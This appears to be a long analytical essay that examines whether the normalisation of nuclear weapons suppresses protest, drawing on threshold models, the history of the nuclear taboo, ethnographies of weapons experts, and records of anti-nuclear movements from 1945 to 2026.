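Even a slight effect of normalisation on people's attitudes might have a large effect on protest, because people watch one another before they act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. The example that follows applies Granovetter's numbers to an imaginary march against nuclear weapons, as an illustration rather than evidence about any real movement.

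Take 100 people whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 marches alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are marching.

Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 comes to see nuclear weapons as slightly more normal, feels slightly more foolish about protesting, and will join only after two others have, instead of one. The thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The first person marches and nobody joins, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. If that one person becomes a little bolder and the threshold returns to 1, the crowd grows from 1 to 100.

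Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, show that everyone joins only if, for every L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails this test at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. They also describe a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1. All its members are keen to join, but nobody does because each is waiting for one other person to go first. An observer would think they were apathetic. Silence on nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that people have accepted them.

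The example exaggerates how fragile protest is. Granovetter did not test the model on real events, and he assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them act with some randomness. In their version, the probability that a person takes part is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold and L the number already taking part, both as percentages of the group, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, one of the settings they used, a person with threshold 2 who sees a single marcher joins with a probability of about 45 percent. Someone will therefore probably join the first marcher, and Macy and Evtushenko found that most of the unpredictability disappeared. A person with threshold 50 would still almost never join a single marcher. If real people behave like this, one citizen becoming slightly more comfortable with the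 bomb is unlikely to stop a movement. To prevent protest, normalisation would have to raise many people's thresholds, or raise some by a large amount.

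## What official language and expert practice show

In October 1953 the American government adopted a policy it called normalisation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 168th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) lists "normalization of atomic weapons" among the points that Robert Cutler, an aide to President Dwight Eisenhower, stressed when briefing the council on a new basic strategy. The administration wanted to normalise the use of these weapons, and spent about five years trying to persuade soldiers, allies and the public to think of them, especially the smaller ones, as ordinary munitions. Few episodes in history come closer to testing whether a government can change what people accept by changing how it talks.

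### Eisenhower's campaign

Nuclear firepower seemed cheaper than large armies, and enemies were more likely to believe a threat to use it if everyone saw it as normal. Under the new strategy, NSC 162/2, the United States would consider nuclear weapons in wartime "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953) told Eisenhower soon afterwards, in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, that the departments responsible could not agree on what that meant.

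*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reconstructed the campaign from council minutes, intelligence estimates and officials' papers. In the military part of the campaign, the services incorporated tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons into their doctrine. In December 1954 NATO accepted that its commanders could plan to use them first against a conventional Soviet attack, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

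The other part was public. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles set out to break down what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. He told reporters in 1954 that atomic bombs were simply more destructive than earlier weapons, and compared their use with the Allied bombing of German cities. Eisenhower said at a 1955 news conference that nuclear weapons could be used "just exactly as you would use a bullet ...", as quoted by the History News Network. In 1957 Dulles wrote that new designs could confine most of the blast and radiation to chosen targets. Meanwhile, Western governments withheld information about radiation, watched peace groups and tried to disrupt meetings of scientists who opposed the arms race.

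The military part succeeded. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (Wellerstein, 2020) reproduces the 1956 version of the strategy, which still aimed to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons". The attempt to win public acceptance failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look as ruthless as Germany had. A year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his nuclear strategy.

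Armed forces can therefore make nuclear weapons part of their daily work while much of the public still finds them abhorrent. The episode also counts against the strongest form of Hanson's claim that governments manufactured acceptance. A popular president with secrecy, money and the attention of the press could not get people to see a nuclear shell as just a large conventional one. However, campaigners were warning about radioactive fallout at the time, and his message might have worked better on a less alarmed public.

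### Why the bomb stayed different

In 1945 it was not yet settled that nuclear weapons belonged in a category of their own. About 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings shortly after the war, and the air force planned to use the new weapon much as it had used older ones. Tannenwald traces the later separation of nuclear weapons from other weapons to several causes that reinforced one another.

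President Harry Truman treated the bomb as exceptional from the start, refusing to give the armed forces custody of it. In 1948 a United Nations commission classed atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction". The Soviet Union, which was behind in the arms race, kept proposing a ban on nuclear use, partly to discredit American weapons. Then hydrogen bomb tests spread fallout around the world, and scientists and peace groups taught people to think of the bomb as closer to poison than to a big explosive. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use, in Korea, Indochina and the Taiwan Strait, also set a precedent. Tannenwald thinks chance mattered too, and that the taboo on nuclear use might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

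The best evidence for the taboo comes from people who resented it. In October 1953, Dulles told the council, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". He was speaking in secret about a restriction he disliked, so he had no obvious reason to invent it. The remark shows that he thought other people held the taboo, but not that he held it himself, and Tannenwald accepts that Dulles and Eisenhower were only adapting to public pressure.

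Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear strategy, prefers the term "tradition of non-use". He argues that leaders held back mainly out of prudence, including the fear of setting a precedent that others would follow. Tannenwald answers that this leaves out the moral language leaders used and their sense of obligation. Whichever of them is right about motives, the records show that some officials believed public revulsion limited what they could do. Attitudes influenced policy in this case, though the policy concerned using nuclear weapons, not owning them.

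### Did the taboo make possession easier to accept?

The taboo may have helped to normalise possession by defeating normalisation of use. Tannenwald's history gives this idea some support. She writes that the taboo could enter treaties and government routines in the 1960s because people widely accepted that the weapons were "for deterrence, not use". The American stockpile peaked in the same decade. She also calls the taboo odd because it allows some states to own the forbidden weapons and openly prepare to use them.

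India is a clearer example. Its leaders had condemned nuclear weapons as immoral for years before it tested them in May 1998. In August 1999 India announced that it would never use them first and criticised the older nuclear powers for refusing to promise the same, so that restraint in using the weapons had become part of its justification for owning them.

The neutron bomb, a small warhead designed to produce less blast and more radiation, is a similar case. In 1977 and 1978 a broad public campaign opposed it, largely because it would make nuclear war seem more manageable, and President Jimmy Carter shelved it. The United States kept the much more destructive warheads already in its arsenal. The campaign, driven by the taboo, had protected the line between nuclear and conventional war without changing the possession of nuclear weapons.

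But in the early 1980s a revived movement challenged possession too, by attacking deterrence itself, and America's Catholic bishops questioned whether it was moral to threaten an act that would be wrong to carry out. The taboo on nuclear use can support abolition as well as possession, since people who find use abhorrent can reasonably conclude that nobody should own the weapons. The campaign for the TPNW argued along these lines.

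Schelling, in a lecture reprinted as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, observed that "conventional" can mean either familiar or established by agreement, and that nuclear weapons are different by agreement. Officials have sometimes protected that agreement for reasons similar to those given by theorists of normalisation. The United States planned to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes but gave up the programme in 1974. There were doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects, but Schelling thought the decisive objection was that it would accustom the world to nuclear explosions.

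None of this shows that the taboo increased acceptance of possession. Researchers would need to know whether people who most firmly reject the use of nuclear weapons are more accepting of possession than other people, and whether strengthening that rejection changes their view of possession. Tannenwald was explaining where the taboo came from, and the papers of American officials cannot show what ordinary citizens inferred from it.

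### Cohn among the strategists

A profession grew up around keeping weapons that nobody should fire. The social scientist Carol Cohn described her time among its members in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). In the summer of 1984 she joined 47 other college teachers at a workshop on nuclear strategy and arms control. She then spent a year as a participant observer at a university centre where nuclear strategists worked, learning their language, listening to them and arguing with them.

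Cohn called the strategists' language "technostrategic". They called attacks on cities "countervalue" attacks, dead civilians "collateral damage", and a bomb "clean" if it released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. Some terms were homely or affectionate, and many of the jokes were sexual. Cohn liked many of the strategists, which made the gap between their manners and their subject more disturbing to her.

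In her account, the vocabulary mattered most because it changed what people were counting. In one example, two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy one missile. A country that fires all its missiles can therefore destroy only 500 of its opponent's. The attacker then has none left and the victim has 500, so a strategist may conclude that the attacker has come off worse. That makes sense as a comparison of missiles, and it is a real reason for the attacker to hold back, but it leaves out the hundreds of nuclear explosions that have just devastated the victim's country.

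Cohn enjoyed learning the experts' language, and it gave her a feeling of control. As she became fluent, she thought less about people under the bombs and found it harder to express her own values. The language had no term for peace, and the closest was "strategic stability". When she used ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or naive. Her account suggests how a profession might teach acceptance without asking anyone to change their opinions, since newcomers who want to be heard learn terms in which abolition is hard to discuss.

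Cohn, however, was one observer describing changes in her own thinking at one institution. Nobody measured her views before and after, or compared her with a similar person who had stayed away. She also remained a critic of the strategists after becoming fluent in their language. Other people might resist the language more easily, or might enter the profession because they already like it. Cohn doubted that strategic reasoning determined which weapons the government bought, and suspected that it often justified decisions made for other reasons. If so, changing the vocabulary would have little effect on the decisions.

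### Gusterson at Livermore

For *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, studied the people who designed them. In the late 1980s he lived in Livermore, California, home to one of America's two main weapons design laboratories. He could not enter its classified areas freely, so he got to know scientists in the town and interviewed both them and the protesters who opposed their work.

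He found that some of the scientists were political liberals and some had opposed the Vietnam War. They came to the laboratory for interesting physics, good equipment and secure jobs, and most worked out their moral position after they arrived. They came to share the belief that they built nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them, and because of this belief, the taboo on use did make possession acceptable to them.

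Gusterson described how the institution reinforced this belief. Security clearance divided insiders from outsiders and stopped scientists from discussing details at home. Nuclear tests were rites of passage. A young designer spent months preparing a device, worried that it would fail, and gained standing with colleagues when it exploded as predicted. Repeated success gave the designers a sense of mastery over the weapons, and Gusterson thought this supported their wider confidence that deterrence was under control. But that confidence does not follow from mastery of the weapons, because a frightened government's actions are much harder to predict than an explosion.

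Gusterson's most important disagreement with Lifton was about fear. Lifton regarded dread as the natural response to nuclear weapons and calm as a sign that people had suppressed it. Gusterson thought people learned both. Activists learned fear at meetings where doctors described in detail what a bomb would do to the listeners' own city, while scientists learned confidence at work. If he was right, a calm person may have had no alarm to suppress, having grown up among people who never felt it. Campaigners could still teach alarm, but they would be competing with what people had learned elsewhere rather than restoring a healthy instinct.

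His fieldwork gives a much fuller picture of motives than a questionnaire could. But people who already rejected weapons work were unlikely to take jobs at Livermore, and those who came to reject it could leave, so some of the agreement he found may reflect who joined and who stayed. Livermore's staff were also a tiny and unusual part of the public whose protest the normalisation argument is meant to explain.

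### In defence of cool analysis

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, thought the real danger was refusing to discuss nuclear war calmly. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states". Kahn guessed that the economy might take one year to recover from two million American deaths, ten years from 20 million and a century from 160 million. Critics thought such precision made nuclear war look manageable. Kahn's moral point does not depend on those guesses. A government that can influence whether a war kills 20 million people or 40 million ought to care about the difference.

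Kahn replied to the critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He compared nuclear war with forced prostitution in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people could not talk about it. When correspondents complained of his icy rationality, he asked whether they would prefer a warm, human error. His reply has force against Cohn, because a surgeon who sees each patient as a frightened person may operate badly, and an official who cannot bear to think about an accidental launch may fail to prevent one. But detachment helps only if analysts have counted the right things, and the example of the 1,000 missiles shows how easily they can leave out the most important one.

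The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, whose phrase about living with nuclear weapons so offended Lifton, made a more moderate case in *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983). Its six members wrote for ordinary citizens who wanted to take part in the debate. They considered abolition and rejected it, for much the same reasons that Schelling later gave. They called for arms control and continual work to make war less likely, and did not tell readers to stop worrying. Unlike a euphemism, the book sets out an argument whose steps readers can examine and reject.

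Kahn's career also shows that cool language does not reliably calm people. His book appalled many readers and helped inspire *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film satire about nuclear strategists. Strategists also kept using this sort of vocabulary through decades when protest was active and decades when it was quiet, so Boyer's objection to numbing applies here too. Cohn and Gusterson document well how professionals express acceptance and pass it on to newcomers, but they did not measure turnout, so their work cannot show whether a different vocabulary would have led more people to protest.

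### Diplomats who repeat themselves

Members of the NPT normally hold a conference every five years to review the treaty, with preparatory meetings in between. Some scholars of diplomacy see these conferences as a ritual, drawing on the sociologists Robert Benford and Lester Kurtz, who analysed the arms race this way in 1987. A ritual in this sense responds to a force people cannot control, relies on recognised experts, identifies an evil and confirms who ranks above whom. The review conferences fit this description because diplomats meet to contain the threat of nuclear war, criticise states that break the rules, and work within a treaty that gives five countries a status it denies to the rest.

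The theory also explains why the process continues despite failure. In one psychological experiment, children who watched an adult handle objects in an elaborate way copied the movements more faithfully when the adult ended by returning the objects to where they had been than when the adult put them in a box, which gave the movements an obvious purpose. Nobody can see exactly how deterrence prevents war. According to the ritual theory, diplomats therefore keep to the accepted procedure and stop asking whether it leads to disarmament. When one plan produces little, they negotiate another, as when they followed the 13 practical steps of 2000 with an action plan in 2010. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers described their step-by-step approach as "the only practical option".

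Official statements show what delegates consider acceptable to say in public, which may differ from what they believe. Many governments also have a practical reason to keep attending NPT conferences, because the treaty helps to stop their neighbours from acquiring the bomb. Nor did decades of repetition make everyone complacent. At the 2010 conference, members recorded their concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear use. Campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons built on that phrase, and seven years later they had negotiated the TPNW outside the NPT. Supporters of the ritual theory reply that rituals also give people an opportunity to rebel. That may be so, but if the theory explains obedience and revolt equally well, it does not help much in predicting which will happen.

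### British newspapers and the official case

Britain's government is planning to make the case to the public for possessing nuclear weapons. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 recommended a public campaign to convey "the fundamental importance and necessity of the deterrent". Much of the national press already presents nuclear weapons this way. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined a frame as a selective account that names a problem, identifies its cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. In the usual British frame, the problem is a dangerous world, the cause is hostile states, the moral judgement is that Britain is a responsible owner of nuclear weapons, and the remedy is to keep them.

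Newspapers often treat people who reject this frame as naive or disloyal. In 2016, when Parliament voted to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear force, *The Sun* showed the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn, who opposed renewal, as a missile on its front page, with the headline "Off his war head". Broadcasters have sometimes kept alternative views off the air. In the 1960s the BBC decided not to show *The War Game*, a film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on Britain. But the Scottish newspaper *The National* regularly gives space to opponents of Trident, and the BBC broadcast *Threads*, a harrowing drama about nuclear war, in 1984.

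These are memorable examples, not a count of everything the press printed, so they cannot show how dominant the frame is or whether it has grown stronger. Its effect on readers is even harder to establish, because people choose newspapers that suit their opinions and editors try to please their existing readers. The official case has also changed little since the Cold War, while support for renewing Trident rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The invasion is a more likely cause of that rise than a frame that already existed, although the frame may have influenced what people concluded from the invasion.

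### What students pictured when the weapons were gone

According to Pelopidas's theory of nuclear eternity, people do not press for a disarmed world because they cannot picture one. Vaughan (2025), in *A Hard Story to Tell*, studied what happens when people are asked to picture one. In spring 2024 he ran two-hour workshops for first-year students on a warfare and strategy course at Aberystwyth University in Wales. He gave them old magazines and newspapers and asked them to make collages on the theme "A future without nuclear weapons". He avoided the word "disarmament" so that students could decide for themselves why the weapons had gone. The workshops produced 33 collages, and Vaughan recorded 30 short interviews about them.

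Many students pictured war. One assembled photographs of twentieth-century battles and said that without nuclear weapons "we would still experience a lot more destruction than with them". Another made a mock newspaper front page about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A third divided the page into a realistic side and an imaginary one, and compared the peaceful half to the nursery rhyme about a cow jumping over the moon. A student who had filled half a collage with words such as "slavery" and "murder" could not say how the absence of nuclear weapons would affect those evils. Others were more hopeful or undecided, and one showed culture and invention in the shape of a mushroom cloud.

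Vaughan attributes the darker pictures to "nuclear exceptionalism", the habit of treating nuclear weapons as separate from the rest of society. Students who thought this way imagined a world without the weapons but with the same armies and rivalries, so they pictured war. Students who were less certain imagined a wider range of futures.

The results fit a different explanation at least as well. Several of these students could clearly picture a world without nuclear weapons and thought it would be worse. That is the argument for deterrence, which they had recently studied, along with its critics, in the same course. The newspapers on the table were full of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which probably supplied some of the images. Vaughan was also their teacher and is openly committed to disarmament, although the interviews gave students a chance to correct his reading of their work. He had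 no comparison group and did not ask whether students with more hopeful pictures were more willing to campaign. A stronger study would randomly assign students to make their collages before or after the lectures on deterrence, then track who signed up for any campaigning.

The collage that bears most directly on protest shows grey figures at work under the words "Born to Work", with hardly any reference to nuclear weapons. Its maker told Vaughan that most people are too busy with their jobs and families to think about the weapons. This describes low salience, and campaigners would have to get such people's attention before offering them a detailed vision of a disarmed world.

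### Who pays for nuclear expertise

If experts teach people to accept nuclear weapons, it matters who funds their work. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas investigated the funding of leading foreign-policy think tanks, which supply governments and journalists with much of their analysis. They found that most took money from governments or companies with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, including arms manufacturers. They also interviewed people who worked in the field or managed its grants. Some described pressure from funders. More subtly, analysts censored themselves, and institutes favoured people whose views would not endanger the next grant.

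An opinion could plausibly become standard among experts this way without anyone ordering it. A researcher who thinks abolition is practical may choose a safer topic, and after some years officials hear few specialists recommend abolition. The interviews are valuable because readers cannot learn from a list of donors what an analyst decided not to write. However, people who felt pressure may have been more willing to talk about it than people who did not. Funders also look for analysts who already agree with them, so a link between money and opinion need not mean that the money changed anyone's mind.

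Historians have begun to ask whether a similar blind spot in their own field helped to make nuclear weapons seem normal. The abstract of *Exploring the normalization of civilization-ending infrastructures in nuclear history*, a paper on this question for a conference in Edinburgh in July 2026, lists three subjects that they had neglected until recently: research funding, the power of films and images to make nuclear danger believable, and the part luck played in avoiding unwanted explosions. Luck may be the most important of the three, because experts who attribute eighty years of survival to good management have more reason to trust the system than those who attribute it to luck. Researchers could test whether funding affects which explanation experts prefer by following analysts who move between institutes with different donors and checking whether their published judgements change.

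## What the history of protest shows

Protest leaves better evidence than private attitudes do, because marches have dates and usually crowd estimates, while nobody recorded when a particular strategist or voter began to take nuclear weapons for granted. For almost forty years after 1945, each wave of protest was larger than the one before, though the waves should have shrunk if familiarity steadily wore down opposition. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) describes three great surges, the last peaking in the early 1980s. No comparable surge has followed, so only the decades since then seem at first to fit the argument that familiarity weakens opposition.

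### From the scientists to the test ban

Scientists who had helped build the bomb began campaigning within months of Hiroshima. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and set out to educate the public. Albert Einstein said in 1946 that they had to carry the facts of atomic energy to "the village square". Pacifists, supporters of world government and Japanese survivors campaigned alongside them. In Meyer's account, this wave lasted only a few years and ended when people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. Habituation explains this decline poorly, because the bomb was still new and people were growing more frightened, though of the Soviet Union.

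Hydrogen bomb tests set off a larger wave of protest from 1954. That year's American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. As Boyer recounts, radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was appearing in wheat and milk. The American government added to the alarm by holding air-raid drills in schools and, in 1961, issuing 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which announced itself in 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement, became the most important American protest group. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) drew as many as 150,000 people to its Aldermaston marches.

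The estimates below come from Boyer, from Wittner's talk and from *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), Wittner's chapter on the movement's collapse.

| Date | Protest | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | March to the United Nations after a SANE rally in New York | 5,000 |
| From 1961 | Women Strike for Peace demonstrations in 60 American cities | 50,000 |
| Easter 1962 | 44 marches in 13 countries | 200,000 |
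| 1964 | Marches in 20 countries | 500,000 |
| June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly 1 million |
| Autumn 1983 | Demonstrations in many countries | 5 million |

These figures are rough, and Wittner openly supports the cause, but ordinary miscounting could not produce the tenfold difference between 1964 and 1983.

The figure for 1964 is surprising, because the American movement was already collapsing. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but the one that spring drew 25, and the union disbanded. Protest elsewhere took a few years longer to fade, and by the end of the decade the movement had almost vanished, though not for lack of sympathisers. In early 1963, people favoured abolishing nuclear weapons by 9 to 1 in Britain, 21 to 1 in West Germany and 96 to 1 in Italy.

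### Boyer's five causes

Boyer's study begins in September 1963, when the US Senate approved a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The main measure of the quiet that followed is the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem, which fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The issue soon dropped off the list. A sociologist who studied student attitudes in 1973 called the atom bomb "a dead issue". Magazine articles about nuclear weapons had multiplied in 1954 but fell steeply in number after 1963, though Boyer gives no yearly counts. Novels and films about nuclear war dwindled too.

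By 1969, nuclear war had lost nearly all its salience as a public concern. In a Gallup poll that year that let people name two or three problems, Vietnam came up in 63 percent of answers and the danger of nuclear war in 2 percent. This is stronger evidence than a question about the single most urgent problem, where the share naming nuclear war could have fallen simply because something else became more pressing.

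Boyer saw little in the arsenals to justify such calm. Both superpowers kept building weapons and testing them underground. The Soviet Union developed larger missiles, while the United States learned to fit many warheads to a single missile and aim each at a different target. The United States also conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, though the earlier period includes most of a voluntary halt in testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Still, the treaty did not end the arms race. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later called it "an arms-control disaster".

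To explain the quiet, Boyer proposed five causes:

1. **Treaties that looked like progress.** The test ban, the NPT and the first US-Soviet agreement to limit missiles, in 1972, persuaded many people that governments were bringing the danger under control.
2. **Lost immediacy.** Tests moved underground, officials played down civil defence, and memories of Hiroshima faded. Television had nothing to film.
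3. **The peaceful atom.** By 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear power plants. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power and medical wonders. In a speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?", Seaborg managed to answer no without mentioning weapons.
4. **Complex and reassuring deterrence theory.** Strategy became the business of a few experts whom the public could not follow. The part that did reach the public was comforting, because it implied that the arms race would end in a stable tie.
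5. **Vietnam and the New Left.** The war absorbed the energy of peace activists, and the student radicals of the 1960s had other priorities.

Treaties and deterrence theory worked mainly by leading people to reassess the danger and judge it smaller. Boyer concedes that they had some reason to. Fear of nuclear war should depend on how likely it is as well as on how many weapons exist, and relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis. The arsenals of 1962 could already have devastated both countries, so enlarging them may have added less to the danger than better relations removed. People had less reason for believing that the test ban was the first step towards a world free of nuclear weapons.

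Lost immediacy comes closest to habituation, but people become habituated to a danger by encountering it repeatedly, whereas a danger loses immediacy when they encounter it less and will notice it again if it returns. Americans saw fewer reminders of the bomb after 1963, so much of their calm may have come from lost immediacy. Calm of that kind would end if the danger returned to public view, even without a change of heart.

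The peaceful atom also belongs with normalisation, since it made atomic energy seem useful and ordinary. Its evidence is the weakest of the five. Boyer quotes officials and magazines that presented reactors as a hopeful counterweight to bombs, which shows how promoters wanted people to feel but not whether people felt that way.

Competition for attention is the best-documented explanation for the movement's decline. In July 1966 SANE's board placed nuclear disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Its director, Donald Keys, wrote that the organisation would much rather work on disarmament but had no choice until the war ended. At the University of Wisconsin, a student group formed to oppose nuclear tests dropped the issue as early as the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. But most of the American escalation came later, from February 1965,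 so the war probably prolonged a decline that had begun without it.

The New Left's choice of causes partly reflected a quarrel between generations. In 1960, after a senator charged that communists had infiltrated SANE, its leaders barred communists from membership, and its student branch broke away. Students for a Democratic Society, the main campus radical group, then sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods, who found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race. The group also assumed, as deterrence theorists did, that the managers who ran the government were rational enough to avoid nuclear war.

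One part of Boyer's account fits none of these headings. If only experts can understand nuclear strategy, ordinary people have reason to think that their opinions don't matter. People who think this lack political efficacy, but they may be as worried as ever.

Even if normalisation is defined loosely, then, perhaps only two of the five causes count as examples of it. All five operated in the same years and Boyer could not measure their separate effects, so the lack of protest from 1963 to the late 1970s is weak evidence that acceptance alone stops people from protesting.

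### What ended the quiet

Most of the five causes reversed in the late 1970s. The Vietnam War ended in 1975, and peace groups could return to campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island power station made civilian nuclear power look dangerous. At the end of that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and a new treaty limiting long-range weapons went unratified in the Senate. Also in 1979, NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe, which Meyer's chapter in *How Social Movements Matter* identifies as the trigger for the movements of the 1980s. The sequence suggests that people responded to a more dangerous world at a time when activists were free to organise them.

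In the United States the new movement gathered around one proposal, known as the Freeze. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a history based largely on White House papers, describes the proposal's first electoral test, in western Massachusetts in November 1980. Campaigners collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot. It passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised to build up American forces.

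Reagan's officials then spoke openly of fighting and winning a limited nuclear war, which should have undermined any calm that depended on keeping nuclear war abstract. By the end of Reagan's first year in office, more than half of Americans polled considered him a nuclear risk-taker. In March 1982 a Newsweek poll found that 60 percent favoured a freeze, although 43 percent had not heard of the Freeze campaign. The following month, people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils about the effects of nuclear war. In June nearly a million people gathered in Central Park in New York, and in the autumn voters approved the Freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

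The dates partly support the idea that official talk undid acceptance of nuclear weapons. The talk cannot have started the movement, because the Massachusetts vote took place before Reagan took office and the European missile decision came even earlier. It may well have enlarged the movement afterwards, but it coincided with new missiles, the largest peacetime defence budget in American history and stalled arms negotiations, any of which could have alarmed people.

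A later case suggests that alarming talk about nuclear weapons is not enough to set off mass protest. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) note that Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons during its war on Ukraine in 2022, and that nuclear weapons are back in public debate. No wave of protest like that of the 1980s followed. The difference may be that the alarming words in 1981 came from a government that American voters could punish, whereas Europeans and Americans in 2022 had no such power over the Russian government. If so, people protested in the 1980s because they had an obvious target and a simple demand as well as fear.

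The Freeze also shows how far acceptance of nuclear weapons had broken down. The proposal drew the largest crowd in American history, and it asked both sides to halt where they were, which would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place. Some supporters saw it as a first step towards abolition, but it challenged the arms race and the prospect of nuclear war more directly than it challenged possession.

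### How the Freeze faded, and protest in 2026

White House officials took the Freeze movement seriously enough to plan against it. In April 1982 Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the Freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide, Red Cavaney, advised colleagues not to mock its supporters, because their beliefs might have moral roots. The administration would agree that nuclear war was terrible and argue that American strength was the way to prevent it. A third aide, James Cicconi, thought the administration could win over part of the movement only by adopting the word "freeze".

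Maar argues that the Freeze failed to decide the 1984 election because politicians adopted its language while diluting its content, and because Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, offered a different escape from nuclear danger. Neither development required people to become comfortable with the bomb. Officials calmed the public by promising to remove the threat, as Meyer's theory of protest would predict. According to Wittner, protest waned somewhat in the later 1980s and declined sharply only when the Cold War ended.

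Protest against nuclear weapons remains small by the standards of 1983. In September 2026, CND members protested in Liverpool by lying down as if dead beneath a 20-foot inflatable mushroom cloud, as McCarrick (2026) described for the campaign in *Mushroom cloud rises over Liverpool as protesters call on Burnham*. A few days later, 35,000 people demonstrated in Germany, as Kronauer (2026) reported in *Young people across Europe stand up to war and militarism*. Their slogan opposed the arms race, conscription and war in general, so only some of them may have had nuclear weapons in mind.

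People still march in large numbers for other causes. Keenan (2026), in *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians*, reported a far larger crowd that October, though for a Palestinian news service with an obvious sympathy for the cause. Even so, weak protest against nuclear weapons does not show that people have come to accept those weapons in particular, because Americans have also stayed at home during a war they strongly disliked. Berrigan (2026), in *Where Are the Iran War Protests?*, observed that the American war with Iran was deeply unpopular and that no mass peace movement had formed against it. Nobody had had decades to get used to that war, so long familiarity cannot explain the lack of protest.

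### Did protest change policy?

Large marches help abolition only if governments respond to them, and that claim needs its own evidence. Wittner's evidence is strongest on nuclear testing. In 1957, when weapons scientists pressed for more tests, President Eisenhower replied that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The following year he complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing voluntarily. Eisenhower disliked the pressure and was speaking to colleagues, so there is little reason to think he was trying to flatter protesters.

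Protesters also had a direct part in the 1963 treaty. Norman Cousins, a co-chair of SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks on a test ban. Three senior officials of the time later gave public pressure much of the credit for the treaty. One of them, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, credited SANE and Women Strike for Peace by name.

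Wittner traces a less direct effect in the 1980s, when protest helped to produce a disarmament offer and then made it too embarrassing to withdraw. European leaders, under pressure from protesters, urged Reagan to make an offer. His administration proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union removed similar ones already in place. Several Western officials supported the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse, and at first it did. When Mikhail Gorbachev later accepted, Secretary of State George Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". The resulting 1987 treaty removed all intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

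Protest also influenced policy through Congress. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, and after years of argument obtained money for 50. Robert McFarlane, another of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that winning the votes for this funding required "an arms control policy worthy of the name".

Sceptics can argue that if protest had strongly controlled nuclear policy, the two would have moved together more closely. NATO's missiles began to arrive in late 1983, just after the largest demonstrations in the movement's history. Parties that sided with the protesters lost nearly every national election, with New Zealand the main exception. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, and the deepest cuts came in the 1990s, when few people were marching. Meyer's *Peace Protest and Policy* describes American nuclear policy as relatively stable over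 four decades in which protest rose and fell enormously.

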